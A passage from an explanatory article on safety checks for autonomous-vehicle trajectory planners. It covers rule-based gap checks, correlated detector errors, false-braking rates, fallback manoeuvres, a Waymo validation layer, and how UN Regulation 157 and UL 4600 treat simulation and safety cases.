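during the manoeuvre. With a safety margin of 20 metres, the rule requires a gap of 116. If the gap is only 90 metres, the check rejects the trajectory even if its predicted score is 0.99. The planner then takes the highest-scoring candidate that passes, and if none passes, the car carries out a prepared fallback, such as braking to a stop.

Such a rule is easy to inspect, and its threshold doesn't shift with the weather or the appearance of the van. It still relies on perception, so the trajectory passes if the detector misses the oncoming car or places it at 120 metres instead of 90. Suppose the scorer and the check each miss an oncoming car in one scene out of 50. If their errors are independent, both fail in one scene out of 2,500. If both rely on the same detector, they can miss the same scenes, in which case the check catches none of the scorer's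 misses. A separate sensor, such as a radar that feeds the check directly, makes the errors more independent. No sensor on the car can see a cyclist hidden behind the van, so the rule also has to include assumptions about what might be there.

Unnecessary interventions limit how strict the check can be. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the check wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the car brakes for no reason three to four times an hour, which could cause rear-end collisions. Waiting for three rejections in a row before braking would prevent much of this unnecessary braking, but it may also delay necessary braking by 0.2 seconds, during which the car and the oncoming car get about 5 metres closer.

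The fallback can itself be dangerous. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but not on a motorway, on a level crossing or in the opposite lane halfway past the van. A good check therefore tests before each step whether the car will still have a safe way out afterwards. For the van, this means checking, until the car is past the point of no return, that it can either finish overtaking or drop back.

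In August 2026, Waymo (2026) described an independent, AI-based validation layer in its cars that monitors every trajectory the Driver proposes. A learned check can detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it needs the same kind of validation as a learned scorer. How well it catches the Driver's mistakes also depends on how much the two have in common. A Waymo post quoted in the forum thread *AI driver learns in simulated environments* lists both trajectories and signals for validating them among the foundation model's outputs. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, some errors could affect both the Driver and the validation layer.

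### Regulations and standards

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires a fallback of this kind. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation also allows manufacturers to use simulation when verifying their safety concept. They must show that the tool is valid for the scenario in question, including how well its results agree with physical tests. A manufacturer that used a world model to simulate cut-ins, for example, would therefore have to compare them with real cut-ins, not just show that the video looks realistic.

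UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard covers machine learning, development tools and safety monitoring after release. A company whose car relies on a learned scorer would need to explain in its safety case why the scores can be trusted and how it would detect if they became unreliable. Neither document sets a maximum rate of missed collisions for such a scorer, so the company has to propose and justify one.
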